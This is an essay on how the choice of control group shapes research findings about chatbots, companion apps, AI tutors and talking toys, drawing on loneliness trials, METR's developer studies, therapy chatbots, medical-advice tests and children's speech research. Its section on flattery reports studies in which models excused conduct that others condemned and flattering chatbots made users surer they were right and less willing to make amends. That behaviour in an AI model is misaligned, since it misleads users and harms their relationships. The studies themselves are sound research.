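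Every family can correctly conclude that its child does better with an AI tutor than she would as the only one in class without it, even if the class as a whole learns less than it would if no one used the tutor.

### What adoption does to the alternatives

Friends are the alternative people worry about most, but there are only arguments, and no data, about whether widespread chatbot use makes friends less available. Tappin suggests that once nearly everyone has a chatbot, the friend you would have phoned may be busy using hers. Surveys measure how often teenagers choose a chatbot over a person, but not how often the person was unavailable because of a chatbot.

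If widespread use of a product makes its alternatives worse, it will distort the net-harm formula. Suppose an evening with a friend scores 0 points of harm, an evening with a chatbot 3 and an evening alone 5. A woman gets a chatbot and gives up evenings with her friend for it, so her net harm is 3 − 0 = 3. The friend, now alone, gets a chatbot too and stops answering the phone. From then on, each woman's alternative to the chatbot is an evening alone, so the formula gives a net harm of 3 − 5 = −2, which counts as a benefit. Each woman would now be worse off without her chatbot, even though both are 3 points worse off than before chatbots arrived.

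Better records exist for services that are shrinking. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research which found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes work by Burtch and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but not on Reddit, where people can talk about anything. Stack Overflow received 1,442 questions in July 2026, down from about 207,000 in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

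Chatbots can't account for that whole fall, because it began around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. But they probably explain much of the recent decline. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), which covers 2020 to 2025, finds the losses concentrated in easier questions and in topics with plenty of earlier material for a model to learn from. Harder and rarer topics held up better, at least until 2025.

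A programmer who gives up her chatbot today can still search old answers, but if her problem concerns software that came out last month, there may be nobody left to ask. Comparing her work with and without the chatbot would count the chatbot's help as a benefit without counting its part in the loss of other help.

The evidence on news publishers is weaker. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) estimates that traffic to 30 large newspaper sites fell by about 13% after August 2024, relative to the top 100 retail sites. Zhao and Berman chose that date because a statistical test found a lasting drop then. Most of the loss came from people who used to visit the sites directly rather than through Google. Readers may have turned to chatbots, or they may just have wanted less news. The experiment that hid Google's AI summaries is better evidence that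 AI answers reduce visits to websites. If this causes a local paper to close, people who have never used AI can no longer read it either.

Institutions might also cut human help because a product exists. A school with a counseling chatbot could leave the post empty when its counselor retires, and the next evaluation would compare the chatbot with no counselor. This fear is reasonable, but there is little data on it. One case is the eating disorders association that announced the end of its staffed helpline while its chatbot stayed online. In publishing, the one industry with figures, Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers were hiring fewer journalists. The share of publishers' job listings for editorial and content work rose, though listings don't show layoffs.

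Adoption could improve some alternatives as well. If people with milder problems turn to chatbots, therapists may have shorter waiting lists for everyone else. This benefit is also hypothetical, but an individual baseline would omit both it and the harms.

### Why ordinary trials miss this

Suppose researchers give a companion chatbot to half the pupils in a school, chosen at random. If the chatbot makes users less available to their friends, the control group gets lonelier too. The difference between the groups then understates the harm, and may even make the chatbot look beneficial. Adding more participants from the same school would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

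Participants in control groups also use AI on their own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this unsanctioned use among the main threats to such trials, along with effects that spread within teams and classes. Even participants who use only a search engine may read an AI-written answer above the results. This also complicates trials that test whether AI helps people with dangerous biological tasks.

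A clear example of adoption undermining a trial comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In the first half of 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first.

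This time, many developers didn't want to risk working without AI. METR (2026) reports that some declined to join, and that 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. The trial was therefore losing developers and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

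The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, and the margin of error also included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger and calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size. It decided to change the study's design.

Forbidding AI in late 2025 also didn't recreate a pre-AI baseline. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A developer who is used to AI may be slower without it than she was in 2021, because she is out of practice and fewer people answer questions on Stack Overflow. That would make AI look more helpful. The missing tasks have the opposite effect, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

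People also choose different work once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four program changes, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a program change, so the same work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. But with AI she chooses to write four documents and make eight program changes, which would have taken twelve hours without it, so the uplift on her new day's work is 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of what she produces is between these two figures.

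The gap widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a program change took five hours before AI and takes one now, and she wants a balance of both kinds of work, the uplift is 67% on her old tasks and 200% on her new ones. The 200% figure compares her with someone who does the new tasks by hand, though hardly anyone would have attempted them that way.

METR has tried cheaper methods, but they rely on guesses about how the work would have gone without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of seven staff members using a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without it. The estimates implied that AI made the work between 1.5 and 13 times faster, but they covered only tasks that people had chosen to give to AI. METR (2026) also asked technical workers how much AI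 had changed the value of their work. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much developers in the first trial had overestimated their speedup.

### Randomizing schools, towns and launch dates

One remedy is to randomize groups large enough to contain the effect. If a chatbot changes how pupils treat their friends, and most of their friends are at the same school, researchers can give it to everyone in randomly chosen schools and compare those schools with the rest. A town might be a better unit for a product that affects youth clubs or the local paper.

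Researchers could learn more by varying the share of pupils who use the chatbot. They could give it to nobody in some schools, half the pupils in others and everyone in the rest. Comparing pupils with and without it in the half-and-half schools gives the effect under an individual baseline. Comparing the schools where everyone has it with those where nobody does gives the effect under a collective baseline. Comparing the pupils without it in the half-and-half schools with pupils in the schools where nobody has it shows how other people's use affects non-users.

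Trials that randomize whole schools need far more pupils than trials that randomize individuals, because pupils at one school resemble each other and share teachers and events. Statisticians estimate that the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between schools. With 100 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so a trial of 2,000 pupils in 20 schools would be about as precise as one that randomized 183 pupils individually.

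Recruitment is hard too. At the universities in the TikTok study, the panel that supplied the participants included only about 7% of undergraduates on average, far below two-thirds. METR is considering the smaller step of assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but METR expects that more developers would refuse to join and that the results would be less precise.

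A company could instead launch a product in different towns at different times, in random order, so researchers can compare towns that have it with towns still waiting. Every town eventually gets the product, and the company only has to delay some sales. But the comparison ends when the last town gets it, so a three-month rollout is too short to show whether the product makes newspapers close or schools stop hiring counselors. Television reached American towns over several years, so economists could study its effects on children long afterward. People in the waiting towns may also get access early, as some Italians did when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy in 2023.

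A trial comparing towns with and without chatbots would not work for Stack Overflow, because programmers in both would use the same site and see the same drop in activity. Researchers can only compare Stack Overflow with other sites, or compare questions that chatbots answer well with those they don't, and they must assume that nothing else caused the difference.

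## Chatbots for support, advice and information: what the control group did

Most experiments on chatbots use an individual baseline, but their control groups did very different things. Researchers have compared chatbot users with people who sat in silence, texted a stranger, waited for treatment, searched the internet or talked to a slightly different chatbot. The results are easy to quote without mentioning the comparison.

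### Loneliness after fifteen minutes and after two weeks

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tried the widest range of comparisons. In April 2023 they recruited people online and paid them to spend 15 minutes chatting with a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-3, chatting with an anonymous stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing (no devices, people or pets). Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

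| Activity | Before | After | Change | Chatbot's effect relative to this activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 | |
| Stranger | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 | +0.3 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 | −3.7 |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 | −11.7 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by nearly 12 points compared with doing nothing, but made no real difference compared with talking to a stranger. About two-fifths of the 12 points came from the control group getting lonelier while doing nothing. That group was told to avoid all people, screens and pets, which few people do in their free time, so the 12-point figure probably overstates how much a chatbot reduces loneliness on an ordinary evening.

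The numbers are also rough. De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question, although including them didn't change the pattern. The four groups had 37 to 58 people each and started at different levels of loneliness, so the gap between the chatbot and YouTube could be due to chance.

A year later, the same team had people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only filled in a daily questionnaire, which took about a minute and a half. Right after their chats, users were about 5.5 points less lonely than the control group. But loneliness in the control group also fell by more than a point a day. Researchers who compared users only with their own first-day scores would have credited the chatbot with that decline too.

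The relief seems to have worn off by the next day. Users averaged 36.6 points before each session, no lower than the control group's scores of about 37, 35 and 33 on days 2, 3 and 5. The abstract of the *Journal of Consumer Research* version (2026) describes the reductions as "momentary".

De Freitas and colleagues also compared chatbots with each other to find out which features mattered. Among 1,381 people, 15 minutes with a chatbot cut loneliness by 8.7 points if it was the friendly companion and by 2.1 if it was a businesslike assistant. A bot that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar had no detectable effect. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, the published version added a comparison with journaling, and the companion reduced loneliness more than journaling did.

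Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison for two weeks and got a much less favorable result. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end, and chatting with Sam worked no better than keeping the journal.

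De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat, whereas Li and colleagues compared loneliness on day 15 with loneliness before the study. Li's team did find an immediate benefit, as students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. The human alternative also differed between the studies. De Freitas's participants chatted for 15 minutes with a stranger on a paid-survey site, while Li's were paired with a fellow first-year student who might become a friend. Students in these pairs were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's study, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, so a chatbot might be more valuable to someone elderly and isolated.

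Some control groups do an activity that resembles chatting but offers no companionship. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Word games are a sensible control for testing whether companionship adds anything to typing words into a device, but hardly any Replika users would otherwise be playing them. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more.

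When the control group gets nothing, the product tends to look better than it is, because people in that group know they have missed out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week trial in which college students given a wellness chatbot had better well-being afterward than students without it. The comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of being in the group that got something.

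### Trials in which everyone used a chatbot

The largest early trial of ChatGPT and loneliness had no group that went without the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to nine kinds of conversation with GPT-4o for four weeks. Each kind combined a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average.

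By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the change of season could explain both, since the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

The trial does allow comparisons between versions of the product. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. The difference is tiny, and the adjustment is questionable because the voice versions led people to talk for longer. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and saw others less, but the trial didn't assign them to heavier use, so other circumstances could explain both. For example, someone whose friends are all away for the month has more reason to feel lonely and more time to chat.

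*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) included people who had barely used the chatbot, and including them changed how the results looked. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how warm the model was and whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics. Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. But people who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics.

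Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 other people, who had a single conversation at the start of the month. The people who had talked about their emotions for four weeks were doing as well as those who had talked about theirs once, while the people discussing politics for four weeks had improved. Without the one-conversation group, the difference between topics could have looked like evidence that confiding in a chatbot is bad for people. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may instead carry "an opportunity cost rather than direct harm". They didn't assign people at random between the four-week and one-conversation experiments, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between topics. It also isn't clear why a month of discussing policy with a chatbot would make people feel better.

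### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study how chatbots affect existing users by blocking their access. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the early summer of 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites for two weeks in one group and for a single day in the control group. The control group therefore used AI as usual for almost two weeks, and its day off gave both groups some experience of quitting.

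Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People in that group also saw others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt more supported. Their mood and working hours didn't detectably change. In a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

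About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Yet in written comments, 8% of those who had quit for two weeks described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as recipes. Comparing ChatGPT with a recipe website would show no harm from ChatGPT, but it would overlook that someone might otherwise have phoned their mother for the recipe.

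This result is compatible with the 15-minute experiments. Chatting with an AI can make someone less lonely than sitting in silence would, and giving up AI can also make them less lonely if they spend some of the time saved with other people.

The experiment has weaknesses. About 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the control group, perhaps because finishing earned the two-week group an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the difference in dropout. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample leaves out the people most attached to it. Participants also knew they had given up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see friends.

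### Following users for a year

Randomized trials rarely last more than a month, so researchers have studied longer use with surveys. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being.

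Zhang and colleagues compared more involved users with less involved ones, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. They adjusted for well-being at the first survey, but they measured in-person contact and current chatbot use in the same second survey, so they can't tell whether people withdrew from their friends because of the chatbot or turned to it after losing touch with them. The association through in-person contact is also small. Users who were one standard deviation more involved spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and that difference predicted well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Almost two-thirds of the original users never answered the second survey.

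Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found only that less connected people later turned to chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Even when chatbot use comes first, both changes can have the same cause. A woman whose marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot in March and feel much lonelier by June because her husband has moved out.

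Studies that include only users have an even narrower baseline. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. A comparison among users can't show whether these people would be better or worse off without a companion.

### Therapy and the waiting list

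Therabot is a chatbot that experts fine-tuned for mental health treatment. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested it on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. About half the participants used Therabot for four weeks. The others were a wait-list control group and got access later.

Symptoms of all three disorders improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list. Scores on a depression questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. The effect relative to waiting was therefore 3.5 points, a little more than half of the users' improvement. A user who felt better after a month would probably have credited Therabot with the full 6.1 points.

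Tappin objects that even the 3.5 points may be too generous, because being on a waiting list can make people worse. Knowing that someone else is getting help is stressful, and people who expect treatment next month may also put off finding a therapist or changing their habits. In 2014, Toshi Furukawa and colleagues pooled trials of cognitive behavioral therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists were less likely to improve than people in control groups who simply got no treatment. Much of that evidence compares patients from different trials, so other differences between the patients could contribute to the gap. Therabot's waiting list did improve, but its members might have improved more if nobody had promised them anything.

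The control group in the Therabot trial was waiting for Therabot, while patients in an ordinary queue are waiting for a human therapist and may take antidepressants, call a helpline or join a support group in the meantime. The usual defense of a wait-list control is that many patients really do wait. To represent those patients, a trial would have to recruit people who were already in a queue, give half of them the chatbot and let both groups do whatever else they would have done.

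The trial can't show how the chatbot compares with therapists, although Tappin notes that the university's press release and the news coverage tended towards that comparison. As in the group therapy trials, the effect could be much smaller if the control group received usual treatment.

Few trials compare a chatbot with an established treatment, partly because such trials need so many people. Researchers need about 25 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, roughly what Heinz and colleagues found for depression. If a chatbot and a therapist differed by only 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 400 people in each group and would have to pay for about 400 courses of therapy.

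Self-help material is a cheaper alternative. In 2017, Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared Woebot, a chatbot that followed prewritten scripts, with an e-book about depression. Among 70 students, depression fell more with Woebot over two weeks, while anxiety fell in both groups. An e-book is a tougher comparison than a waiting list, but Woebot worked quite differently from current chatbots, which compose their own replies.

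### Flattery

The study that prompted Tappin's essay is Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. It compares chatbots with humans, and a flattering chatbot with an unflattering one.

The 49% figure comes from the first comparison, which covered 11 leading models. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they took the human answers to 3,027 general requests for advice from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists. These answers affirmed what the person had done 39% of the time. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models answered that the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of these cases.

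The human rate for those 2,000 posts was zero because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts that the forum had voted against. A best friend who took the poster's side even once would also have been more sycophantic than this baseline. The 51% is still worrying because the models often excuse conduct that a crowd of strangers condemns.

In the second comparison, people were randomly assigned to an AI that flattered them or one that did not. In the preprint's live experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past for eight rounds. Those with the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The published paper includes three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

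The unflattering AI in one experiment had instructions to condemn the user, so the results can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of condemnation. Suppose people who had talked to nobody would rate how right they were at 5 out of 7. If flattery raised the rating to 5.2 and condemnation lowered it to 4.2, the two groups would differ by one point, and 0.8 of that would come from the condemnation.

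Cheng and colleagues have a reasonable case for their choices. They say they used the human answers to describe how common flattery is, not to define how a model should behave. People often ask for advice because they want an outside opinion, so a columnist or a crowd of strangers is a fair standard for good advice. In the live experiment, participants recalled quarrels similar to ones where the crowd had blamed the person asking, so an AI that disagreed with them was probably closer to what an impartial adviser would say. The flattering AI also endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, which made that half of the comparison realistic.

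This defense works for the design question, but it doesn't answer Tappin's objection that users might otherwise have talked to a sympathetic friend.

Some of the same researchers have since used a milder control. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering version of GPT-4o with a neutral one, whose replies passed through a second step that removed validating language. They wanted to separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of not being challenged. After 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict with one of the two versions, the groups did not differ detectably in how much they blamed the other person or in how well they took that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that their use of a critical AI as the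 control may explain part of the effect they found.

Flattery still had an effect in a longer experiment, which followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. People who regularly discussed personal problems with a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral AI. Users of the flattering AI spent just as much time with other people. The experiment also had a group that used no AI, but the main findings compare the flattering and neutral versions, so they show the effect of a chatbot's design rather than the effect of using one.

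Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues came close to Tappin's preferred baseline. They asked 592 people to name the friend, relative or partner they would normally consult about a problem, then had them discuss the problem with an AI. Those who got the flattering version felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, and expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand. But nobody was assigned to discuss the problem with that person instead. Assigning half the participants to the chatbot and half to the person they had named would answer Tappin's question fairly directly, if the people named agreed to take part.

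### Political facts and medical decisions

Researchers can check people's answers to factual questions against the truth. In two experiments that Tappin describes, people answered questions about US crime rates and vaccine safety after exploring the topic with ChatGPT, searching the internet or doing no research. The chatbot users and the searchers were indistinguishable in accuracy, and both were more accurate than the people who did no research. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found the same pattern in Britain in 2025, in trials with 2,858 people that used more advanced chatbots and covered more topics, including climate change and immigration.

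The claim that chatbots make voters better informed would be true compared with doing no research, but unsupported compared with searching. The realistic baseline depends on the voter. Someone who would have looked up the crime figures anyway gains little accuracy from a chatbot, while someone who would not have bothered to search may gain a good deal.

Chatbots do less well when compared with material written by experts. Tappin cites a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with material from bodies such as the World Health Organization. People who used the chatbot sometimes ended up with beliefs at least as accurate as the control group's, and sometimes with less accurate ones. Fact-checks by GPT-3.5 helped people distinguish true headlines from false ones less than fact-checks written by researchers did. These are high standards, since few people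 with a question about vaccines would read a World Health Organization report if they didn't have a chatbot.

For chatbots that try to change people's votes, the relevant baseline is what a campaign would have done without one. Tappin reports that recent chatbots have a consistently large persuasive effect compared with no message and a smaller one compared with a written message, and that the evidence comparing them with video ads is mixed. But people are paid to take part in those trials. Outside a trial, many more people will sit through a 30-second ad than will discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot for ten minutes, so a chatbot could be more persuasive per person and still change fewer votes.

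The gap between a model's knowledge and its benefit to users is most striking in medical advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

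The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. A developer who tested only the model and compared it with an unaided patient would have expected a large benefit.

All three of those models date from 2024, and today's are much more capable. Their users may not do much better, though, because the 2024 models could already supply most of the answers. People left out symptoms or didn't act on correct suggestions. A newer model would help if it asked better questions and made its advice harder to misread. As of mid-2026, Tappin knew of no trials comparing the most advanced models with search or expert information. Anyone who repeats the medical trial will also find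 that many people's usual source is now a chatbot.

### The experiments side by side

| Product | Control condition | Direction of effect | What the comparison does and does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 companion, 15 minutes | Doing nothing, YouTube or a stranger online | Less lonely than doing nothing; no clear difference from a stranger | Brief relief; no evidence about friends or family |
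| GPT-4 companion, one week | A daily questionnaire | Less lonely right after chatting | Repeated brief relief; no sign that it lasted to the next day |
| Supportive chatbot, two weeks | Texting a fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | Worse than the student; no different from the journal | Lasting loneliness among new students; no evidence about isolated older people |
| Replika, three weeks | Word games | No detectable difference | Evidence against a large effect; a small one remains possible |
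| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Very small differences | Effects of voice and topic; no evidence about going without |
| Emotional chats with Llama, four weeks | Political chats, or a single chat | Slightly worse than political chats; no different from a single chat | A possible opportunity cost; the single-chat comparison wasn't randomized |
| ChatGPT in daily life | Two weeks without AI | Slightly lonelier with AI | Effect of a pause for existing users; no evidence about never having started |
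| Therabot, four weeks | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms | Better than waiting for Therabot; no evidence about therapists |
| Flattering chatbot | Critical chatbot | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends | Effect of a design choice; no evidence about talking to a friend |
| Flattering chatbot, three weeks | Neutral chatbot | Slightly less satisfied with social life | Effect of affirmation; no evidence about using no chatbot |
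| Chatbots for political facts | No research, or internet search | More accurate than no research; no different from search | Gains for people who wouldn't have searched; the most advanced models are untested |
| Chatbots for medical decisions | People's usual sources | No better | Results for 2024 models and written scenarios; no evidence about real illness |

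## Toys and tutors: compared with tablets, adults and ordinary lessons

Companies that sell AI toys compare them with screens, while researchers who study young children compare them with people and ordinary toys. Some evidence is relevant to each comparison, but apparently no study has recorded what children give up when they get a talking AI toy.

### Screens or people

*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI toys are marketed to parents as "screen-free companions". That pitch is timely, since 40% of American two-year-olds have their own tablet, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics center at the University of Chicago.

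Chinese companies use the same pitch, according to the business news site Huxiu's article *AI，正在替你“养”孩子* ("AI is 'raising' your child for you", 2026). They advertise the toys to parents as screen-free educational aids, but at product launches they describe them as friends who understand feelings. A parent who thinks she is buying a clever reading aid will compare it with a tablet app, but if the child treats the toy as a friend, it may replace a human friend. SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,004 American parents of children up to age 8. A majority didn't want AI toys to act as their children's friends, though nearly one in five did.

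The researchers' standard is higher. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026), a November article, says that "a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy" and that AI toys often break this rule. By that measure, a talking bear should be compared with a silent one. Dana Suskind compares the toys with people. In NPR, Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), a July article, she describes shared laughter and patient answers as "a form of nourishment no algorithm, however sophisticated, can match".

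Suskind also has a reason to reject the comparison with tablets. The psychologist Patricia Kuhl proposed that social interaction opens a "gate" in young children's brains, which would explain why babies learn language much better from a live person than from a screen. Suskind thinks AI can open this gate in a way that television can't, so a toy might teach a child more than a tablet does. But the same ability makes the toy a closer substitute for a person. A child who wonders why the sky is blue can ask the toy instead of her father, which she can't do with a cartoon.

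Many families can't provide the human attention that researchers recommend. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) points to parents who work several jobs or lack child care, and Suskind fears that being raised by humans will become a luxury. In Brookings' *AI and toddlers* (2026), a podcast transcript, early childhood researcher Sweta Shah gives the example of a single mother with two jobs who may want to read to her child but not have a free moment.

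Her child may need an hour with an attentive adult but not get one, even without the toy. The toy could therefore do more good in her home than in a richer one, much as early television seemed to help most where parents read least. But it could also do more harm if it replaces what little conversation he has. Suppose his mother gets home at six, cooks until seven and talks with him for half an hour before bed. A toy that keeps him busy while she cooks takes little away from him. If he takes it to bed and talks to it instead of her, he loses most of the day's conversation.

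### Screens and adult speech

The best support for the toy makers' comparison is evidence that children hear less speech when screens are on. *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk When Children Are Aged 12 to 36 Months* followed 220 Australian families, using small recorders that the children wore. It found that at 36 months, each additional minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer words from adults, 4.9 fewer sounds or words from the child and 1.1 fewer conversational turns. At that rate, an extra hour would correspond to about 400 fewer adult words and 66 fewer turns. It found no association at 12 months.

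The researchers adjusted for the mother's education and other differences between families, but they didn't assign anyone to watch more. Something else, such as a parent's illness, could therefore explain part of the association. The margin of error for adult words is also wide, from 1.5 to 11.7 fewer words per minute.

Families also use screens in different ways. *The Relationship between Language and Technology*, a systematic review, describes research by Dimitri Christakis and colleagues on children from 2 to 48 months old. When the television was on and no adult joined in, children vocalized less and adults said fewer words to them. The review recommends that adults watch with children and talk about what they see. A toy will therefore compare more favorably with a tablet that a child watches alone than with one she watches with an adult.

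This evidence suggests that a tablet often leaves children with less conversation, so an AI toy would need only modest benefits to do better. It doesn't show that AI toys are good for children. Adults might talk more around an AI toy than around a tablet, because a parent can hear what the toy is telling the child and join in. But they might also hear the child chatting happily with the toy and leave to do something else. Researchers could find out with the same kind of recorder, provided the software could distinguish the toy's voice from an adult's.

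Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, a developmental psychologist who also appears in the Brookings podcast, says children aged four to eight average about four hours of screen time a day. But that total doesn't show which hours a toy would replace, and the same problem arises with teenagers and companion chatbots.

### Stories from a machine

Ying Xu and colleagues have run some of the few experiments that directly compare a machine with an adult. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (2022), they randomly assigned 117 children, aged three to six, to four versions of a story session. Either an adult or a smart speaker read the story, either straight through or with pauses to ask questions and respond to the answers.

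The questions helped children understand the story and kept their talk on the subject, and the talking device's questions helped about as much as the adult's. The device was therefore beneficial compared with a story without conversation, but it made little difference to comprehension compared with an adult who asked questions.

An earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that the result also depends on what researchers measure. In *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (2021), 90 children heard a story and had a guided conversation with either a smart speaker or an adult. Both groups understood the story equally well. The children with the adult gave longer, more relevant answers with more varied words, while the children with the speaker pronounced their answers more clearly. The adult therefore did better if practice in talking matters more than understanding the story.

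Even this is a narrow test of human company. In a story session with set questions, an adult has little chance to bring up the child's own life, such as the time their dog ran away. The format also helped the speaker, because the researchers had planned its questions around one story, whereas a toy that improvises about anything can go wrong in many more ways.

Xu has also worked on television characters that ask children questions and respond to them. Hirsh-Pasek cites this work as an example of promising AI for children. She distinguishes learning products from toys that present themselves as friends, and thinks young children should avoid the latter. If such programs become common, tablets will be a better alternative to the toys than they are now, and toy makers will benefit less from their favorite comparison, which is with tablets.

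*ELLA* (2026) describes a storytelling robot that ten children aged four to six used at home for eight days. Each child had four target words, such as "gumption" or "clumsy", and the robot made up stories that repeated them. By the end, the children recognized an average of 2.8 of their four words, a gain of 2.6.

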